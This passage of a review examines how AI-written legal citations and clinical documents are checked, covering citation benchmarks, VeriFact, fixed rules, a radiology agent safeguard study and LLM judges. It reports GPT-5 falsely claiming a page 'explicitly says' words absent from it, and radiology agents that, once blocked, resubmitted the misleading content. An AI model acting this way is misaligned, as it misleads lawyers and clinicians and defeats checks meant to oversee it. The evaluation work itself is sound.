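| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 55.5% | 11.6% | 77.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.2% | 48.5% | 15.6% | 64.0% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.0% | 44.3% | 7.7% | 64.6% | 18.6% |
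| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |

Of the fourteen models, GPT-4o caught the largest share of wrong pages in opinions, but it also flagged half of the correct citations in briefs, so its flags are weak evidence of an error. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the fewest false alarms and missed the most wrong pages. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught more errors and raised slightly fewer false alarms. Every model did better on briefs than on opinions. Verma suggests that briefs may make narrower claims, which would make a wrong page easier to notice, but did not test this.

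The labels are not always correct, because a changed page may support the claim by chance, for example when a court repeats its point. A model that accepts such a citation is then wrongly marked as missing an error. To check the labels, Verma asked three legal analysts with litigation experience to judge 23 citations from each collection. On average they agreed with the intended label 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs, though one analyst agreed on only 70% of the briefs. All three judged the same ten citations in each collection, and were unanimous on nine from the opinions and eight from the briefs. These results show that most labels are sound, but the sample is too small to show how much the remaining errors distort the scores. Some of the false alarms may also be real errors by the lawyers or judges who wrote the original citations.

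### Why a shared topic passes for support

Two pages of the same opinion usually concern the same dispute, and often the same statute and doctrine, so they share most of their vocabulary. The case that the invented brief cites for a duty to warn, for example, probably contains the words "hospital", "duty" and "warn" on many of its pages. A model that in effect checks only whether the page is on the right subject will reject a citation to an unrelated case but accept one to the wrong page of the right case. In many kinds of fact-checking, a source on exactly the right subject usually confirms or contradicts the claim, but a legal opinion often does neither, because a court may describe a rule, explain the arguments for it and then decide the case on another ground.

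Verma examined the incorrect page citations that GPT-5 had accepted. In one example, a court had quoted *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation* for the principle that "statements must be analyzed in context". The quotation is on page 364, but Verma had changed the citation to page 371, which describes competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the changed citation and explained that the case "explicitly says" something very similar, but the words it gave do not appear on that page. About two thirds of the accepted errors came with a similar explanation. A lawyer who read such an explanation instead of the page would have no reason to doubt the citation.

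GPT-5 may sometimes have answered from memory. In another example, it wrote that a page of *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* "expressly states" that a worker suing for age discrimination must prove that age was the decisive cause. The Supreme Court did hold this in *Gross*, but the holding is on a different page. Models can recall famous cases from their training text, which could make them more likely to miss that the supplied page is about something else. Verma did not test this explanation, and it would not apply to cases missing from a model's training text.

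A text search could detect many of these errors without a language model. Most of the wrong-page examples contained a quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 accepted, the quoted words were missing from the page. The search would need to allow for the brackets and omissions in lawyers' quotations. A checker should search for quoted words first and use the language model for claims in the brief's own words.

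In a small additional test, Verma replaced correctly cited cases with legally related ones. Each replacement was an earlier case that the court in the correctly cited case had distinguished or criticised. Under the ordinary instructions, the models caught 68% to 100% of these substitutions, a higher share than they caught of the wrong pages. The results therefore do not show that such substitutions are harder to detect than wrong pages, as Verma suggests they may be. The comparison is rough, however, because each set contained fewer than 40 examples.

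### Stricter instructions

Verma then gave the models stricter instructions. The models had to check that any quoted words appeared on the page and that the page itself, not just the case in general, supported the claim. They could write that the page "expressly states" something only if it contained the words or a close paraphrase. The instructions also included an example of a page on the right topic that did not support the claim.

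Recall for wrong pages rose in every configuration, by 10 to 28 percentage points on opinions and 7 to 36 on briefs. GPT-5 also improved by 10.5 points on claims that quoted nothing, so missing quotations do not explain the whole gain. False positive rates also rose, by 1 to 25 points.

Verma concludes that the stricter instructions made the models flag more citations overall without making them better at telling wrong citations from correct ones. That describes GPT-4o-mini well, since with them it caught 93.0% of the wrong pages in briefs but also flagged 71.7% of the correct citations. The conclusion seems too harsh for Claude Opus 4.6, whose recall on briefs rose from 54.0% to 77.3% while its false positive rate rose only from 5.4% to 7.1%. Stricter instructions are probably worth using with a model that already raises few false alarms.

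### A brief with 60 page citations

Suppose a lawyer uses these models to check another brief as long as the invented one. All 60 citations are pinpoint citations, and three cite a page that does not support the claim. At the rates Verma measured on briefs, GPT-5.4 with reasoning would catch about 2.5 of the three errors (3 × 82.0%) and raise about 8 false alarms (57 × 14.4%). Claude Opus 4.6 would catch about 1.6 errors and raise about 3 false alarms. The table also shows the results for the stricter instructions.

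| Model and instructions | Errors caught, of 3 | False alarms, of 57 | Chance that an unflagged citation is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, ordinary | 2.5 | 8.2 | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, stricter | 2.7 | 12.0 | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 1.6 | 3.1 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, stricter | 2.3 | 4.0 | 1.3% |

Before the check, each citation had a 5% chance of being wrong. Under the ordinary instructions, that chance falls to 2.5% if Opus 4.6 passes the citation and to about 1% if GPT-5.4 does. With the stricter instructions, Opus 4.6 would catch nearly as many errors as GPT-5.4 does with the ordinary ones and raise about half as many false alarms.

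For a single brief, reading the five to fifteen flagged pages is a modest job, but the errors the model misses are a greater concern. If its misses are independent, GPT-5.4 with ordinary instructions would miss at least one of the three errors 45% of the time. A lawyer who must be sure of every citation still has to read all 60 pages.

These numbers are approximate. The recall figures for briefs are based on at most 145 citations. The false positive rates cover all correct citations in the briefs, including the many without a page number, and the rate for pinpoint citations alone may differ.

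### Commercial legal research tools

In 2024, Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools failed on 17% to 33% of questions. Their test is older than most of the models Verma used, so these rates describe how early tools performed. The rates also cannot be compared with Verma's results, because they are shares of questions rather than citations and count both false answers and answers whose real sources did not support them.

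Verma's results also can't replace a newer test of the tools, because Verma's models only had to judge citations they were given, while a research tool has to choose the case and write the claim. Williams's complaint that hardly any published testing exists for legal work applies here. A law firm that wants a current figure for its own tool may have to produce one by having lawyers read the cited pages for a sample of answers.

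### Medical answers and the pages they cite

Wu and colleagues built SourceCheckup because paying doctors to check thousands of citations is too expensive. For the 2024 version, they downloaded 1,200 pages, 400 each from the Mayo Clinic's website, UpToDate (a reference work for clinicians) and Reddit. GPT-4 wrote a question from each page, and five models answered the questions and listed their sources. GPT-4 also judged whether the sources supported the claims.

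To test GPT-4 as the judge, three doctors reviewed 284 pairs of claims and sources. GPT-4 agreed with individual doctors about 85% of the time, about as often as the doctors agreed with each other (85.2% on average). It agreed with their majority verdict 88.0% of the time, but a majority verdict varies less than one doctor's opinion, so the higher figure doesn't show that GPT-4 did better than a doctor. Doctors also reviewed 110 claims by GPT-4 with web search that the judge had marked as unsupported, and agreed with the judge on 105 of them. The judge's flags were therefore usually right, but this review can't show how many unsupported claims the judge missed, because the doctors looked only at flagged claims.

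*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of claims and sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of claims had no support in the cited sources, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such claim. Across the seven models, between 50% and 90% of answers lacked full support.

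A claim counted as unsupported in these figures may still be true. The model may have drawn the fact from its training text and cited a page on the same subject that doesn't mention it. Whether or not the claim is true, a patient can't confirm it by clicking the link.

### Newer models and exact quotations

Zhang and colleagues tested newer models in September 2026, with a stricter form of citation. They had a model write 222 questions from four American guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Fourteen models then answered the questions using relevant sections of the guidelines. Each model had to follow every claim with a short quotation, copied word for word from the guideline, so that a clinician could confirm the claim without opening another document.

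A simple program checked that each quotation appeared in the section. An LLM judge then decided whether the quotation alone supported the whole claim. This makes the failure that Verma found in GPT-5 less likely, because the judge is given only words that the program has already found in the source. When a quotation lacked a detail in the claim, the judge searched all the sections the model had read for the missing evidence.

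| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims the quotation fully supports | Claims with full support after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

The low figure for Claude Opus 5 mostly reflects quotations that were too short. For example, it wrote that a woman should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Its quotation contained the dose and the purpose but not the twelfth week. Of the 401 Opus 5 claims that their quotations did not fully support, 347 included a detail missing from the quotation, and 40 made a recommendation sound stronger than the guideline did. Opus 5 also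 wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, but it scored lower even on sentences of similar length. When Zhang and colleagues explicitly told the models that the quotation must support every point, most of the models improved.

The verdict therefore depends heavily on how much text the judge sees. Opus 5 seems to fail on most of its claims when the judge sees only the quotation, but fails on about one in seven when the judge sees the full sections. A clinician who reads only the quotation likewise cannot tell whether the twelfth week came from the guideline.

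Two of the study's authors labelled 70 cases without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with the judge about as closely as with each other. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was also one of the fourteen models under test, but comparison with two other judges showed no sign of bias towards its own answers. GPT-5.4's 92.7% and GPT-4o's roughly 70% cannot be compared to measure progress, because GPT-4o had to find its sources on the open web, whereas Zhang and colleagues chose questions that the guidelines could answer. They describe their test as close to the best case.

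### Checking answers against guidelines

A checker can also ignore an answer's citations and look for its own evidence. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for questions about cancer treatment. It checks answers against a collection of medical guidelines, cut into short passages.

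GPT-4o first writes an answer from the seven passages closest to the question, then splits it into atomic facts, typically seven. For each fact, the system fetches seven new passages, and GPT-4o labels the fact true or false. It rewrites the false facts and checks them again, up to three times, then works the corrected facts back into the answer. The system accepts facts about the patient that appear in the question, since no guideline would contain them. It therefore wouldn't catch a mistake in how the question describes the patient.

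People with medical training judged the results on four sets of questions.

| Question set | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on prostate cancer, used to tune the system | 78% | 4% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| 60 on prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 0% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| 40 real patient cases from a tumour board | 46% | 1% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
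| 65 on neurology | 52% | 0% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

Vladika and colleagues measured the 78% recall on the same questions they had used to adjust their instructions. On new questions, the system found only about half of the wrong facts. Its false positive rate was very low, so precision stayed high even though wrong facts were rare.

The hallucination detection rate of up to 80% in the paper's abstract comes from using Google's MedGemma 27B on the tuning set. The main version, which uses GPT-4o, found 50% of hallucinations on the tuning set and between 0% and 38% on the other sets. These percentages are based on very few cases. In the set of 60 questions, about 2% of the 404 facts were hallucinations, or roughly eight, so 38% probably means that it found three.

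The benefit was largest for real patient cases discussed by a tumour board, a meeting of specialists who agree on a patient's treatment. Half of those answers improved, compared with 10% in the set of 60. The tumour board cases were harder and had no ready answer in the guidelines, so the first drafts had more room for improvement. But one scientist under supervision judged these answers, while four physicians judged the set of 60 without seeing each other's ratings. The 50% figure therefore needs confirmation from more reviewers.

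Automatic correction can also introduce errors. In the tumour board cases, 17% of the correct facts that the system wrongly flagged became false when GPT-4o rewrote them. A hospital could avoid this by using the system only to flag facts and having a clinician rewrite them.

Vladika and colleagues also compared the system with a simpler method, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer without checking each fact. On a separate test of adherence to guidelines, GPT-4o gained 1.1 points from fact-checking and 2.9 from self-criticism, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained about the same from both. Unlike self-criticism, fact-checking lets a reader see which passage belongs to which fact, although the best method for linking them put the right passage first only 75% of the time. The whole procedure generated and processed about ten times as much text as writing the first answer did.

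### What a pass proves

A correct pass shows that the claim matches the text the checker read. Copying is the easiest way to pass, and Wu and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that a system could get a perfect score by quoting its sources word for word. A claim that accurately reflects its source will pass even if the source is mistaken, retracted or out of date. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat support and clinical correctness separately.

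A reliable source may also be wrong for the situation, as the 30-day rule is for the client in the invented brief. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, treats this as a separate question, which a checker answers by looking at a study's design, its date and the kind of people it covered.

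## Checking clinical text against the patient's record

Statements about a particular patient, such as whether she had a CT scan or what her cardiologist said about apixaban, have to be checked against her own record or, for a visit note, against the conversation it summarises. A guideline may show that a treatment is sound, but it contains no facts about her care. Medical answers usually link to the page they rely on, whereas a sentence in a discharge summary has no link and may condense a laboratory result, two nursing notes and a specialist's letter, so a checker has to find the evidence before judging the sentence. The record may also contradict itself, because it includes clinicians' beliefs from the first day along with what they had learned by the last.

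### How VeriFact works

VeriFact, the Stanford system that often marked clinicians' own sentences as unsupported, automates this search (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025). It cuts the text being checked into pieces of about 100 words and splits each piece into sentences or into atomic claims written by a language model, Llama 3.1 70B. It does the same with every note in the patient's record and stores the results, which the researchers call facts, in a database.

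For each claim, the program searches the database for facts that resemble it in meaning or share its words, and another model ranks the results by relevance. Up to 50 facts go to an LLM judge, along with details such as the type and date of the note each came from. The judge explains its decision and chooses one of three verdicts:

- **Supported:** the record fully backs the claim.
- **Not Supported:** the record contradicts the claim or backs only part of it.
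- **Not Addressed:** the record does not mention the matter.

In one example, Llama summarised the hospital stay of a 77-year-old man with a bile duct infection. VeriFact split the summary into 30 claims and marked 27 as Supported. One of the other three was that doctors had put him on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. He did have septic shock and a breathing tube, but according to the nursing notes, the tube was for a procedure. A reader who knew only that he had both would probably have accepted the claim.

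Splitting the text can also introduce errors. Another summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions that the tests had ruled out. Llama turned this into a claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which that scan cannot detect.

The most important setting was the number of facts the judge received. On claims from clinicians' own summaries, raising this number from 5 to 50 increased agreement with clinicians from 69.7% to 79.1% in one version of the system. Agreement still seemed to be rising at 50, the most the researchers' hardware could handle.

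In this test VeriFact searched only written notes and reports, so it could detect the wrong creatinine value in the invented discharge summary only if a note mentioned the right one. A database query suits numbers better. *Dossier fact checking in electronic health records while preserving patient privacy* describes a system in which a language model turns a claim into a query on the patient's structured data, such as tables of results. The model receives the claim and the database layout but never the record itself, and a physician can review the rows the query returns.

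A drafting program can also add the missing citations. TechTarget reports that in a ten-week pilot at Stanford, a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted hospital summaries with citations every night for 11 physicians.

### What 93.2% agreement means

To test VeriFact, Chung and colleagues used the records of 100 patients from MIMIC-III, an anonymised collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Each patient's hospital stay was described in two accounts, one by a clinician and one by Llama 3.1 70B. Three clinicians judged every statement in both accounts against the patient's notes. The majority verdict became the reference standard, and further clinicians settled cases where all three disagreed. The first round took 1,618 hours for 13,290 statements, or about two and a half minutes per judgement. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), the final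 released dataset, has 13,070 statements.

The study appeared in the journal *NEJM AI* in December 2025. According to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026), VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' verdicts 93.2% of the time, while the highest agreement among the clinicians was 88.5%.

These two figures do not show that VeriFact checks records better than a clinician. As in the test of GPT-4 as a judge of medical citations, the higher figure is agreement with a majority verdict and the lower one is agreement between individuals. The figures may also be for different units of text. In the 2025 preprint, VeriFact's best result of 92.7% was for whole sentences, but the 88.5% was for atomic claims, on which VeriFact scored 88.8%.

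Judging by how often the clinicians agreed with each other, the average clinician sided with the majority on about 94% of atomic claims and 92% of sentences in the model-written summaries. This assumes that nearly all their disagreements were two against one. The estimates favour the clinicians somewhat, because each clinician's own vote helped decide the majority. VeriFact probably performs at about the level of one clinician, which is still useful because it can check every sentence of every summary.

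High agreement with clinicians can also hide missed errors. If VeriFact was right about the man with the bile duct infection, 27 of the 30 claims in his summary were correct. A program that marked every claim as correct would then have agreed with the clinicians on 90% of them but missed all three errors.

VeriFact did worst on the statements that matter most to an auditor, those that the record does not support. It often chose Not Supported where the clinicians had chosen Not Addressed. One of its best versions never gave the verdict Not Addressed to a sentence in the model-written summaries, although that verdict fits a pure invention such as the CT scan in the hypothetical discharge summary. The mistake is fairly harmless if a physician looks up everything that VeriFact does not mark as Supported. It matters more if the physician treats the two verdicts differently, for example by deleting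 contradictions but keeping new information.

The clinicians also found these statements hard to judge. Among statements that at least one of them had marked Not Supported, two clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time. When three clinicians split two to one, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, which gives a rate of one third. All three must therefore have rarely agreed that a statement was unsupported. This makes the reference standard weakest for the errors that a checker is supposed to find.

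VeriFact did worse on summaries written by clinicians than on those written by Llama. Even when the researchers merged the two negative verdicts into one, agreement was only about 79%. This is partly because MIMIC-III lacks notes from ordinary wards and outpatient clinics, which the original writers could read. But clinicians at any hospital also add knowledge that isn't in the record when they edit a draft. Chung and colleagues therefore expect VeriFact's agreement on atomic claims to fall from 88.8% towards 79% after such edits. A hospital would do better to run the program before the physician edits the draft.

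All the judges in the final study were open models from 2024 and 2025, such as Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. Current models may do better, especially at telling the two negative verdicts apart.

### Fixed rules

Fixed rules can find some errors in a clinical document without a language model. A fixed rule compares one item with another, or with a table, and always gives the same result for the same input. The simplest rule checks that required fields are filled in. It would catch the empty allergy field in the invented discharge summary, but it would accept "no known allergies" even if nobody had asked the patient.

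An allergy rule compares each prescribed drug with the patient's recorded allergies, and must be programmed to recognize, for example, that amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin. A left-right rule compares the side named in the summary with the side in the radiology report. It can raise a false alarm if the patient has had problems on both sides.

A dose rule should read its values from the laboratory system, not from the document it is checking. Suppose the woman in the discharge summary weighs 58 kg and takes apixaban for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The American prescribing information halves the usual dose of 5 mg twice a day for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: an age of 80 or more, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a creatinine of 1.5 or more. Her true creatinine is 1.8, so she meets two conditions and should get the lower dose. If the rule uses the summary's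 incorrect creatinine of 1.3, she meets only one, and the full dose passes the check.

The next table sets out what each kind of check should find in the invented discharge summary, judging by how the checks work.

| Error | Comparing claims with the notes | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Empty allergy field | Misses it, as there is no claim to check | Catch it |
| A chest CT scan that never took place | Probably catches it | Catch it if they look for a report of the scan |
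| Creatinine of 1.3 instead of 1.8 | Catches it only if a note gives the value | Catch it by comparing with the laboratory's result |
| "Cardiology advised stopping apixaban" | Catches it if the search finds the cardiologist's note | Miss it |
| Old dose of the blood-pressure drug | May pass it, as early notes give the old dose | Catch it if the current medication list is right |
| Missing advice to rescan the lung | Misses it | Catch it only if the radiologist entered the advice in a coded field |
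| Advice to resume ibuprofen | Probably misses it, as advice is neither true nor false | Catch it with a rule on combining ibuprofen and blood thinners |

The ibuprofen advice is an error of judgement, but a simple rule can catch it because pharmacologists have already documented that the combination is dangerous. Rules miss errors that nobody anticipated, and they can't be applied directly to prose. A program must first extract the drug, the dose and the side of the body from the sentence. If a language model does this, its mistakes carry over into the check.

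### Rules and a model checker in radiology

In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) measured what rules achieve and what a language model adds to them. In October 2026, they had six AI agents carry out documentation tasks in a simulated radiology department. The tasks included recording who had been told about an urgent finding, preparing the radiology part of a tumour board discussion, and updating the status of a recommended follow-up scan.

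The researchers used 48 invented cases that three radiologists had revised. For 43 of them, they also made a second version in which one document from outside the department contained a plausible falsehood. In one, a transfer letter named the wrong side for a collapsed lung. Each of the six agents worked through all 91 versions under each of three sets of safeguards, for a total of 1,638 runs.

The weakest set had only basic system checks, such as access permissions. The next set added 11 rules, which checked, for example, that a cited source existed, was the current version and belonged to the right patient and examination. The rules also blocked an agent from recording that someone had communicated a finding unless the record showed it. The last set added an LLM checker, Gemma-4-31B, which read the sources and judged whether they supported the agent's proposed entry. If a check blocked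 an entry, the agent received the reason and could revise the entry up to twice.

A program that didn't use a language model then compared the entries with the radiologists' reference. The main measure was the share of runs with at least one high-severity error, meaning one that could immediately affect the patient's care.

| Safeguards | Runs with a high-severity error | Blocked actions | Blocks that were justified |
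|---|---|---|---|
| Basic checks only | 19.4% | 0 | |
| Basic checks and rules | 16.7% | 196 | 36% |
| Basic checks, rules and LLM checker | 13.2% | 595 | 32% |

Together, the rules and the LLM checker removed about a third of the serious errors. The effect of the rules alone is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.1 percentage points in the serious error rate to a rise of 0.5. Adding the LLM checker lowered the rate by a further 3.5 points (interval 0.7 to 6.3). The study cannot show which method is better on its own, because the LLM checker was used only on entries that had passed the rules.

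The rules had a modest effect because they checked where a statement came from without interpreting the source. A transfer letter that names the wrong side of the body can still be genuine, current and about the right patient. The agents had mostly read the false information and accepted it as true. They opened the misleading document in 83% of the relevant runs, equally often whether or not they later made a serious error, and 58% of the seriously wrong statements in those runs cited it. Even with all the safeguards, 17.4% of the runs with a misleading document ended in a serious error.

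When the researchers replaced Gemma with a stronger checker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, it blocked about half as many actions and did not reduce the errors. They suggest that the remaining errors look well supported to any checker. That is plausible, but they made this comparison with only two of the agents, and its confidence interval is wide enough to include a worthwhile improvement.

About two thirds of the blocks stopped a correct entry. Half of the rules' unnecessary blocks came from a single rule, which rejected any claim about a status that the researchers had not defined a check for, so a hospital could probably reduce these blocks by writing more checks. The unnecessary blocks did not measurably reduce the number of tasks completed correctly, because the agents could revise their entries, but in a hospital a person might have to look at some of them. A serious error remained in 24% of the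 runs with at least one justified block, sometimes because the agent deleted the blocked statement and submitted the misleading content again.

The choice of agent mattered more than the safeguards. With only basic checks, the rate of serious errors ranged from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3. Another Claude model helped draft the cases, which may have given Sonnet an advantage. All the cases were synthetic and in German, so these rates do not predict errors in a real department. The study did not test any rules on doses or allergies.

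### When the record is wrong

VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, but records contain misdiagnoses and misunderstandings. Clinicians also often copy text from one day's note into the next, which can repeat an error long after someone has corrected it elsewhere.

Suppose a junior doctor misread the cardiologist's note in the invented case, wrote "apixaban stopped per cardiology", and copied the line into the notes for the next four days. Five entries would then support the sentence "Cardiology advised stopping apixaban", and only the cardiologist's note would contradict it. VeriFact removes exact duplicates before the judge sees them, but slightly altered copies remain and can look like independent confirmation. A better check would give the most weight to the note written by the person whose advice the sentence reports.

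Dates can help with outdated entries, such as the old dose of the blood-pressure drug. Chung and colleagues conclude that the judge made little use of the order and timing of the facts, but their results for atomic claims from model-written summaries are more encouraging. In one version of the system, agreement corrected for chance rose from 0.81 to 0.88 (1 is perfect) when the judge received facts in order of date instead of relevance. There was almost no gain for whole sentences.

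A record may also be nearly empty, for example when a patient is new to the hospital and their old records have not arrived. VeriFact would then mark many true statements as Not Addressed. Even a long record has gaps. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI tools that write notes from speech, cites a finding from nursing that 50.5% of the patient problems staff discussed aloud never reached the written record.

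### Notes made from speech

AI scribes record a consultation, transcribe it and have a language model write a note from the transcript. The recording is the best standard for checking that note. The patient's earlier record is a poor one, because the purpose of a visit is often to learn something new. If a patient mentions chest pain for the first time, no earlier entry can confirm it.

The recording may no longer exist. O'Kane and colleagues write that products differ in how long they keep audio and transcripts, and that automatic deletion is preferable where appropriate. In *Socio-Technical Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems*, Elsayed (2026) likewise recommends keeping as little raw audio as feasible. The reason is privacy, since patients talk about their families, money and mental health, and an outside company may store the recording. Elsayed also notes that the clinician is legally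 responsible for the note, while the company controls how the system handles the data.

If only the transcript is kept, a checker can find errors that the language model made in summarising it, but not errors in the transcript itself. In a test that O'Kane and colleagues describe, a speech recognition system changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day into at least ten minutes. A note that repeated this error would match the transcript. Speech recognition systems also often drop or mistranscribe short replies such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which can reverse a patient's answer to a question about symptoms. One compromise would be to keep the audio until the clinician has signed the note, so that anyone who doubts a sentence can listen to that part of the conversation.

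### How much AI-written notes invent and omit

In the studies of AI scribes that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, reported rates suggest that 1.47% of sentences in AI-written notes contained invented content, and that the notes omitted relevant content from 3.45% of transcript sentences. Reviewers judged 44% of the invented sentences and 16.7% of the omissions serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The review doesn't name the model and covers work published through 2025, so current products may do better or worse.

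The two rates have different denominators, and a conversation is usually much longer than the note about it. If a consultation has 150 sentences and the note has 40, ten such notes would contain about six invented sentences, two or three of them serious. They would also have about 52 omissions, about nine of them serious. Serious omissions would be roughly three times as common as serious inventions, even though an invention is more likely to be serious than an omission.

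Part of this depends on what people expect a note to contain. O'Kane and colleagues cite a comparison in which AI left out less than clinicians did but invented more. They also report that when different AI scribes processed the same consultation, only 35.8% of statements were consistent between them.

A claim-by-claim check cannot find omissions, so a summary containing only one true sentence would get a perfect score. This may have favoured Llama in the VeriFact test, where its summaries had a median length of 164 words and the clinicians' had 334. To look for omissions, a checker can split the transcript or the record into facts and search for each one in the note. For a discharge summary, this produces a long list of harmless omissions unless somebody first decides what the summary must contain. Eminovic and colleagues were able to have their LLM checker look for omissions because each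 task had written rules and a narrow purpose. For the patient with the spot on her lung, a hospital could similarly require the discharge summary to include every follow-up scan a radiologist recommends.

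## Using a second language model as reviewer

SourceCheckup and VeriFact use a language model for one narrow step, comparing a claim with a passage. An organisation can also use a model as an "LLM judge" by asking it to evaluate a finished text. An LLM judge can assess qualities that a database lookup cannot, such as whether a discharge summary is well organised or whether an answer fits the patient's question.

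### Three formats

*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of asking for a verdict.

| Format | Example of a question | Answer | Typical decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring against criteria | How accurate is this summary? | A score, often from 1 to 5 | Is this system good enough to use? |
| Choosing between two texts | Which summary is better organised? | One of the two, or a tie | Which of two systems should the hospital buy? |
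| Flagging a defined violation | Does this section contain an error that could harm the patient? | Yes or no | Can this text go out, or must someone look at it first? |

Flagging is the format closest to an output audit. A physician who saw only an accuracy score of 4 out of 5 would not know that the creatinine value in the invented discharge summary is wrong. Scores are more useful for comparing systems, as in HealthBench, a test in which a model grades medical answers against criteria written by physicians.

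An LLM judge can rank systems well without being reliable on single texts, because errors in individual scores partly cancel out in an average. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 models by an automatic score for their written answers to legal questions. An LLM judge and human experts scoring blind each produced nearly the same ranking as the automatic score (correlation above 0.88). That supports using the judge to choose a model, but it doesn't show how often the judge is wrong about a single answer, which a lawyer checking one needs to know.

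### Measuring agreement with experts

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of experts. The simplest measure is the share of items on which they agree. Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each gave verdicts at random while keeping their usual rate of each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts rather than disagreement between the raters.

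As with VeriFact, high agreement can hide missed errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sections of text contain a harmful error, and a judge flags ten of them along with ten sound sections. The table compares this judge with a program that passes every section. It also includes Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure, which Pakull and colleagues used because kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all items belong to one class.

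| Measure | Judge that finds half the errors | Program that passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 98% | 98% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0 |
| Recall | 50% | 0% |

Only kappa and recall separate the two, and only recall shows directly how many harmful sections would get through.

### Scoring summaries of patient records

The best-known favourable result is for using language models to score text. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested language models as judges of summaries that language models had written for physicians about to see a patient. Each summary covered three to five earlier visits. Seven physicians had scored the summaries with the PDSQI-9, a questionnaire designed for AI-written clinical summaries. It has 1-to-5 scales for whether a summary is cited, accurate, thorough, useful,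 organised, comprehensible, succinct and synthesised, and an item for whether it contains stigmatising language.

The judge received the same notes, summary and instructions as the physicians. With five worked examples in its prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the physicians on 40 summaries reserved for testing. Each evaluation took the model 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents, while the physicians took about ten minutes.

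The 0.818 compares the median of seven physicians with the median of seven runs of the judge, but the time and cost are for one run. A hospital that used all seven runs would pay about 35 cents per summary. Running them one after another would take about two and a half minutes, which is still far less than a physician would take.

The version of the intraclass correlation that Croxford and colleagues chose also ignores constant differences, so a judge that always scored one point higher than the physicians would get a perfect result. This matters because o3-mini typically matched the physicians' score or exceeded it by one point. Its scores could still rank summaries correctly, but a hospital that released every summary to which o3-mini gave an accuracy score of at least 4 would release some that physicians had scored 3.

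Replacing one physician with the judge did not measurably change the panel's reliability, though six physicians remained on it. On a second task, which used 31 summaries of patients' active problems, the correlation was 0.710. Neither result shows how often the judge detected individual dangerous errors, since the physicians scored whole summaries.

### Judging answers to surgical patients

A newer study, *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026), allows a direct count of missed errors. It used 1,285 exchanges between 112 Mayo Clinic patients and an AI assistant that answers questions before and after surgery. Two physicians independently classified each exchange, then discussed any disagreements. They decided first whether the assistant should answer the question, and then whether it had responded correctly. A correct response could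 be an accurate answer, a referral to emergency care or a refusal to discuss something outside its role, such as insurance.

The judge gave the same one of four classifications in 93.1% of cases, with a kappa of 0.852. If the four classes are reduced to correct and incorrect, the results are:

| | Physicians: correct | Physicians: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 878 | 35 |
| Judge: incorrect | 50 | 322 |

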